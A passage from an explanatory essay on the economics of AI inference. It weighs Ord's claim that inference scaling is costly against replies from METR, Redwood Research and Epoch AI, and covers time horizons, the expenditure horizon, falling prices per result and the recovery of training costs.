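| More compute for the same task | 1 hour | $60 | $120 | 50% |

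If the agent moves on to 100-hour tasks at the same hourly cost, each task will cost $600, compared with $12,000 for a person. If spending on the one-hour task instead rises another tenfold, the agent will cost $600 for work a person would do for $120. A chart of cost per task would show the same tenfold increase in both cases.

Redwood Research expects a better model mainly to extend the early part of the curve, where the slope is about 1 and the agent's cost stays a fixed fraction of the human cost. It suspects most progress in 2025 was of this kind. It allows for exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied partly on making good use of far more compute relative to human cost. Where answers are easy to check, it expects extra compute to bring poor but still useful returns, with the time horizon doubling for perhaps every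 eightfold increase in compute. Its charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the argument without providing evidence for it.

Ord's hourly cost already separates the two cases in the table, since it stays at $6 for the larger task and rises to $60 for the same task. He also says that if task length and cost both tripled every year, agents would stay equally competitive with people. The reply therefore refutes any argument that infers unsustainable spending from a growing cost per task alone, but Ord's December analysis doesn't make that argument. The disagreement is about whether hourly costs have risen.

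The hourly price also depends on the point on the curve. A model can offer longer tasks at a low hourly rate and still be very expensive near its limit. A company can avoid that expense by giving the model shorter tasks, but the high cost near the limit matters to anyone who expects companies to use each new model up to the full task length in METR's headline figures.

Epoch AI makes a different objection, that Ord compared only models that were state of the art at release, while the price of a given capability falls quickly afterwards. Ord also expects users to wait for prices to fall. If they fall quickly, a high price at release delays the use of a new capability but doesn't prevent it.

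### Whether hourly costs rose with the time horizon

METR's David Rein gave a much lower estimate of agents' costs than Ord in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), recorded in September 2025. He said that METR had been limiting agents to about 8 million tokens per attempt, which on longer tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person. METR therefore didn't regard cost as a major concern then. Rein expected that to change as models learned to use more inference compute on very long tasks.

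The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fit his account. Its time horizon was about 2.7 hours, and that much human work would cost $324 at Ord's rate. METR saw only modest gains beyond five million tokens, which would cost $324 only if the price were about $65 per million. Even GPT-6 Astra's later price was lower, at $50 per million output tokens, and most of an agent's tokens are usually cheaper than output tokens because the agent is rereading earlier text that the provider has stored.

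The token counts in METR's public data allow estimates based on what each run consumed instead of its limit. Successful runs on tasks close to each model's time horizon cost roughly 3% of the human price, and this share didn't rise from one frontier model to the next. For GPT-5, the median successful run on a task of one to two hours cost about $1.29. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when counting only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

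These estimates rely on list prices and an assumed mix of input and output tokens. Successful runs may also come from the cheaper tasks of a given length. Counting failed runs raised the cost of some reasoning models, including o1 and o3, but didn't produce an upward trend. On present evidence, the cost per task rose as agents took on longer tasks, but the cost per hour of human work probably didn't. Ord was right that people who extrapolate time horizons should check the cost, but his evidence for a rising hourly price doesn't hold when actual spending is used instead of limits.

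According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that range by May 2026. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, so the human baseline is least certain for the tasks on which agents are most likely to become expensive.

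Longer horizons in future would not prove that costs had stayed flat, because part of the increase could come from higher spending on inference, as Ord noted in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. METR would have to publish spending alongside each new horizon to test this.

### Whose hour, and how reliable

The human rate of $120 depends on who does the work. METR's contractors averaged about five years of relevant experience but didn't know the projects they worked on. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers did.

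If a maintainer also charged $120 an hour, work that takes a contractor an hour would cost between $7 and $24. By Ord's method, GPT-5 costs $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, so it would not clearly be cheaper than the maintainer. An agent at 3% of the contractor's rate, or $3.60, still would be. An agent can therefore save money for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but it would save much less for a team that knows its own code.

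At its 50% time horizon, an agent completes only half of its tasks, so a user who pays for every attempt pays twice the price of one attempt per completed task, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Retrying helps less than the 50% figure suggests. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

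Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. If a user keeps the same spending limit but accepts only tasks of the shorter length, the limit per hour of work is four to six times higher.

### The budget at which people become cheaper

In July, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent does better below that budget, and the person does better above it.

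METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors, had an AI model judge the effort behind past entries, and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make training another 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

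Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Expenditure horizon, GPT-5.5 | Expenditure horizon, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
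| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The results depend heavily on METR's estimate of what human work costs. If people work 2.5 times more cheaply than METR assumes, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon shrinks 27-fold. In most runs, around 70% to 90% of the cost came from experiments on the chips rather than inference. METR thinks its software let the agents run too many experiments, but doubts that fixing this would dramatically change the results.

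An agent that beats a person for $1,000 often can't do so again with the next $1,000. METR compares this to apple-picking, since the agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found them, more money buys little. GPT-5.5, for instance, produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's, partly because some changes worked only for the exact target in the contest.

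But the newer models stayed cheaper than people up to larger budgets than the older ones did, which is the kind of progress Redwood Research described. All the models tested are now out of date. The Decoder noted in *METR introduces a new metric...* that METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

A buyer who can hand the work over to a person should do so before the expenditure horizon, the point where the agent and a person would achieve the same total for the same money. METR puts the best moment at the point where spending the next dollar on a person would achieve as much as spending it on the agent. By the expenditure horizon, the last dollars spent on the agent have already been poor value, much like the last 75 minutes of GPT-5's two-hour tasks on Ord's chart.

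## Costs paid once, costs paid at every use, and falling prices

An AI company's prices have to cover both training, which it pays for once, and inference, which it pays for with every answer. Write T for the cost of training, N for the number of answers the model gives in its lifetime, and c for the inference cost of one answer. The average cost of an answer is then

T/N + c

Selling more answers lowers the training cost per answer but not the inference cost. This is why Ord regards inference scaling as a problem for AI companies, while RL training started out as a small addition to the training bill. He wrote in October 2025 that major companies were already starting to use more compute to serve customers than to train models, and that the cost of inference "can't be made up in volume".

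### Ten times the training or thirty times the tokens

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, gives 10 billion answers and uses one cent of inference for each. Training adds another cent per answer, so the total is two cents. To try to improve the model, the developer could spend ten times as much on training or let the model write 30 times as many tokens. On one mathematics test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest answers were 30 times as long as its predecessor's.

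| | 10 billion answers | 100 billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Ten times the training, same size of model | 11 cents | 2 cents |
| Ten times the training, larger model | about 13 cents | about 4 cents |
| Thirty times the tokens | 31 cents | 30.1 cents |

With the model's size unchanged, the extra training adds nine cents to each answer at the lower volume and less than one cent at the higher, while the extra tokens add 29 cents at both. For 100 billion answers, the total bill is $2 billion with the extra training and about $30 billion with the extra tokens. The extra training costs $900 million once, so it is cheaper than the extra tokens above about 3.1 billion answers ($900 million divided by $0.29).

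The row for a larger model shows that training can also raise c. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) use the rule of thumb that a model's size and its compute per token grow with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a model with ten times the pre-training compute is about three times as large and costs about three times as much to run. Scaling up pre-training therefore also raised the cost of every use, though by much less than a 30-fold increase in tokens would.

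The example also assumes that both options improve the model equally. For RL, Ord estimates that ten times the training improves a model only about as much as three times the tokens. If all of T were RL training, matching its improvement with extra thinking would add about two cents per answer instead of 29, and the extra training would cost less overall only above roughly 42 billion answers. The less a model gains from RL training, the more answers it must produce before that training becomes cheaper than extra thinking.

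A developer also doesn't have to use long reasoning for every question. In his report on AI governance, Ord points out that a developer could spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger pre-trained model costs more on every question. In the example with 100 billion answers, the developer could give 30 times the tokens to about 3% of them for the price of the extra training. At 10 billion answers, it could do so for 31%. The added cost is therefore highest for products in which nearly every request needs long reasoning.

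### Access, business and regulation

Ord expects high inference costs to make access to AI less equal, because people with more money can buy better answers from the same model. OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the versions that used the most inference compute. Ord also expects the first human-level AI systems to have less immediate impact, because if each task needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

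For developers, the change would make AI less like the software business, where high initial costs and the low cost of serving each extra customer favour a few large companies. Ord thinks smaller companies might find it easier to compete if much of the cost came with each use.

Rules that identify powerful models by their training compute would also become less reliable. Parts of the EU's AI Act apply from 10^25 calculations, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 might use 10,000 times the inference compute to match one trained with 10^27. He doesn't conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training, and inference scaling often reaches a plateau. But he wants regulators to test models with large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice already requires developers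 to take inference compute into account.

How long these effects last depends on how quickly c falls. A problem that is too expensive to solve this year might become cheap to solve before a government finishes writing a rule about it.

### How fast a fixed result gets cheaper

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepted that inference costs can be high at first but doubted that they stay high. It estimated, "very roughly", that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

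Its example comes from the FrontierMath benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million at its low effort setting. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold despite the eightfold saving in tokens. A threefold fall in eight months equals about a fivefold fall in a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

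If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a 30-fold increase in cost disappears in roughly 18 to 25 months. The answer that cost 30 cents of inference in the example would then cost one cent. Epoch AI imagines a job that AI can first do for $50,000. At the faster rate, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, compared with $2,000 after two years at the slower rate.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar range from a larger dataset covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

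| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A value below 1 means the cost rose, so the coding data from SWE-bench Verified are consistent with no progress. The other two benchmarks show rapid falls in cost, but the intervals are too wide to determine whether five or ten is the better figure.

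These rates are far below an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 10 to 1,000 times a year. Epoch AI's study tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for newer models using more tokens. Epoch AI now considers that estimate poor evidence on this question.

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token.

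In one example, an o3 model released in January 2025 answered GPQA Diamond questions for an average of 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, got the same score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less. Both models got 81.25% right, which is equivalent to 75% after correcting for guessing among four options.

That fall is much faster than 13-fold a year because it begins when a model had only recently reached the score. On average, costs fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached a score (about 75-fold a year if sustained) and by 32% a quarter two years later (about fivefold a year). Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern, with costs on GPQA Diamond falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Extrapolating from the first months after a breakthrough will therefore overestimate how fast costs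 fall in the following years.

Both teams relied on benchmarks, which probably overstate the savings. Epoch AI wrote in February that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that models below some minimum size can't be capable general agents, no matter how good their training is. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train specifically for the tests, and that real users don't constantly switch to the cheapest model.

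### Where the savings come from

Distillation trains a smaller, cheaper model on examples of reasoning written by a more expensive one. In the cost formula, this lowers c and adds to T, since the developer pays for the examples and the new training run once. Higher volume then spreads that one-time cost over more uses, which again lowers the average cost per use.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search algorithm called the network thousands of times to look ahead. The network with search was slower than the network alone but played better, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves it chose and the results of its games. The improved network then guided the next round of search, and DeepMind repeated this for 40 days and 29 million games.

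Distillation took a program that began with no knowledge of Go to an Elo rating of 3,055, the level of a professional player, without any search. With search, the final network reached 5,185. That gap of 2,130 points is so large that the version without search would almost never beat the version with it. A developer can move some of the benefit of inference into training and still leave a lot that users get only by paying for search at each use.

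Ord noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen an AI company repeat this cycle successfully with language models. Epoch AI's argument requires only one round, in which a small model learns from a large one's reasoning.

Developers can also train models to reason in fewer tokens, and they can make each token cheaper. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Other methods store less of the earlier text in memory or skip parts of it.

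According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the core code that performs the model's calculations, and this and related work reduced the cost of serving customers by 20%. At the same time, OpenAI cut Luna's price for input tokens from $1 to $0.20 per million. A 20% saving would explain a cut only to $0.80. The rest must come from other savings or a smaller profit margin, and outsiders can't tell which.

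Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They assumed that competition keeps the price of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, close to the cost of running them. If prices fell faster across all models than among open-weight ones, they attributed the difference to competition. They then removed the effect of better chips, using an Epoch AI estimate that the same computing performance gets 30% cheaper a year.

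| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Algorithms here include better training data and distillation. On these figures, they account for most of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond, and their contribution is nearly the same on both tests. Competition explains most of the difference between the two totals. Competition can't keep lowering prices indefinitely, because a company can give up its profit margin only once.

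Chips may contribute more than you would expect from their raw computing speed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. Its measure of this capacity also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that in July 2026, Luna at maximum effort scored the same on a capability index as OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.4 had in March, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. A customer would save that much only if both models used the same number of tokens, and Luna may well have used more at maximum effort.

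In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured prices across the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. Zhu matched more than 21,000 listed prices with estimates of model capability based on benchmark scores. At a constant level of capability, the typical price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. That is a 1.7-fold fall a year, compared with Epoch AI's 13-fold.

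Epoch AI counts only the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index includes models that a buyer seeking the lowest price wouldn't choose. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell about 1.6-fold a year for models above the January 2025 median and about 2.3-fold for those above the top-quarter cutoff. The 1.6-fold figure is close to the 1.7-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond. Less capable models were already cheap, so their prices had less room to fall.

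Hardly any of the decline reached customers who stayed with the same model. Existing models' prices fell by 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. The decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, and there was no clear decline in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu's estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated rate of decline from 40% to 29% a year, with an interval that includes zero. The study also used list prices, so it leaves out any discounts for large customers.

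Zhu could not tell whether the price per completed task, the price that matters most to the argument about inference scaling, was rising or falling. One version of the index rose by about a third a year, another fell by about the same proportion, and every interval included zero. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be cheapest for some score. Zhu therefore withdrew a result on task prices that had appeared in the paper's first version, and says the data can't be used to test Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate.

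### Cheaper results and dearer records

While reaching a given score got cheaper, setting a new record got more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3 to 18 times each year. In their example of how both can happen, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a 1% improvement needs 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

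This example uses the slower rate of each trend, a fivefold fall in the price of a fixed result and a threefold rise in the price of the record, and starts with a record that costs $1 per task.

| Year | Current record | Previous year's record | Original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | | $1 |
| 1 | $3 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $9 | $0.60 | $0.04 |
| 3 | $27 | $1.80 | $0.008 |

A customer whose needs stay the same soon pays almost nothing, but the bill triples every year for a customer who always wants the best. Waiting a year to buy each new level saves 80% compared with buying it immediately, but the bill still triples every year.

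The rise in the cost of record scores is less certain than the fall in the cost of a fixed score, because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The rise also can't last long on any one test. Once ARC-AGI-1 was nearly solved, better scores cost far less than o3-preview's had. Expensive records are then set on harder tests, such as the long command-line tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). Running the full benchmark cost about $285 with the cheapest model, Hunyuan hy4, and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, which got the best results.

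Every model spent between 83% and 99% of its budget on tasks it never solved. Astra used an average of $664 on each unsolved task and $101 on each solved one. Costs grow over time because an agent has to reread a longer history at every step. Across all models, the first hour produced 58% of the solutions for 18% of the money, while the third produced 21% for 51%. A solution in the third hour therefore cost almost eight times as much as one in the first. A buyer could avoid much of the expense by stopping early, but the hardest tasks would then go unsolved.

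Higher spending also contributed more to progress on some benchmarks than on others. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond came with higher costs, and that progress among models below a fixed price had levelled off by November 2025. On mathematics and coding, progress was nearly as fast with costs held constant. They suggest that RL may have helped more on those tests, since it doesn't directly make each answer more expensive. Ord would reply that RL raises the cost of answers indirectly, by teaching models to use longer reasoning.

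Falling prices also make little difference to tasks far beyond an agent's time horizon. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in its work, succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, and costs 5% as much as a person per attempt. The average number of attempts needed doubles with each extra hour, so retrying is cheaper than a person only up to about 4.3 hours. If the price fell tenfold, the limit would rise only to 7.6 hours. A model that failed half as often per hour would raise it to 8.6 hours at the original price.

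If setting records keeps getting more expensive, Gundlach and colleagues expect access to the best models to narrow to wealthier users and organisations. Ord raises the same concern, but for most capabilities the inequality would be temporary. It would matter most where being first is valuable, as in computer security or finance, and least where last year's answer is just as useful. Independent researchers face a related problem because they have to test the newest models while those models are still expensive.

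### Recovering the cost of training

Falling prices help customers but make it harder for a developer to recover T. It has to do so before someone offers the same capability for less, which took about four months in the case of GPT-5.4. In the original example, training added one cent to each of 10 billion answers. If a cheaper rival takes the remaining sales after a third of those answers have been sold, training has cost three cents per answer. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why customers should stay loyal when a cheaper or better service is always a few months away.

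The cost of training is also rising. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research showing that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year for frontier models since 2020. To keep the training cost per answer (T/N) constant, each year's models would have to give 3.5 times as many answers as the last. Higher volume therefore lowers the training cost per answer only for companies whose sales volume grows faster than their training costs.

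OpenAI defends its heavy spending by arguing that its revenue rises with its compute. Ord doubts that the compute causes the revenue. The two would rise together even if demand drove both, because a company that sells more answers has to run more chips. If it sells N answers at a price p, and each costs c to produce, its revenue is pN and its inference bill is cN, so both grow with N.

OpenAI's explanation would be more plausible if chips were scarce, since a company that is turning customers away can sell more as soon as it has more capacity. If chips were standing idle, extra compute would bring in nothing until demand caught up or a better model attracted new customers. We can't tell which is the case from total revenue and total compute. We can't work out profit from them either, because a company that triples both its revenue and its costs also triples any loss.

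If Ord's argument about costs is right, revenue and compute should be closely linked. A company selling ordinary software, by contrast, can add millions of customers without buying many more computers, so its revenue can grow much faster than its computing bill.
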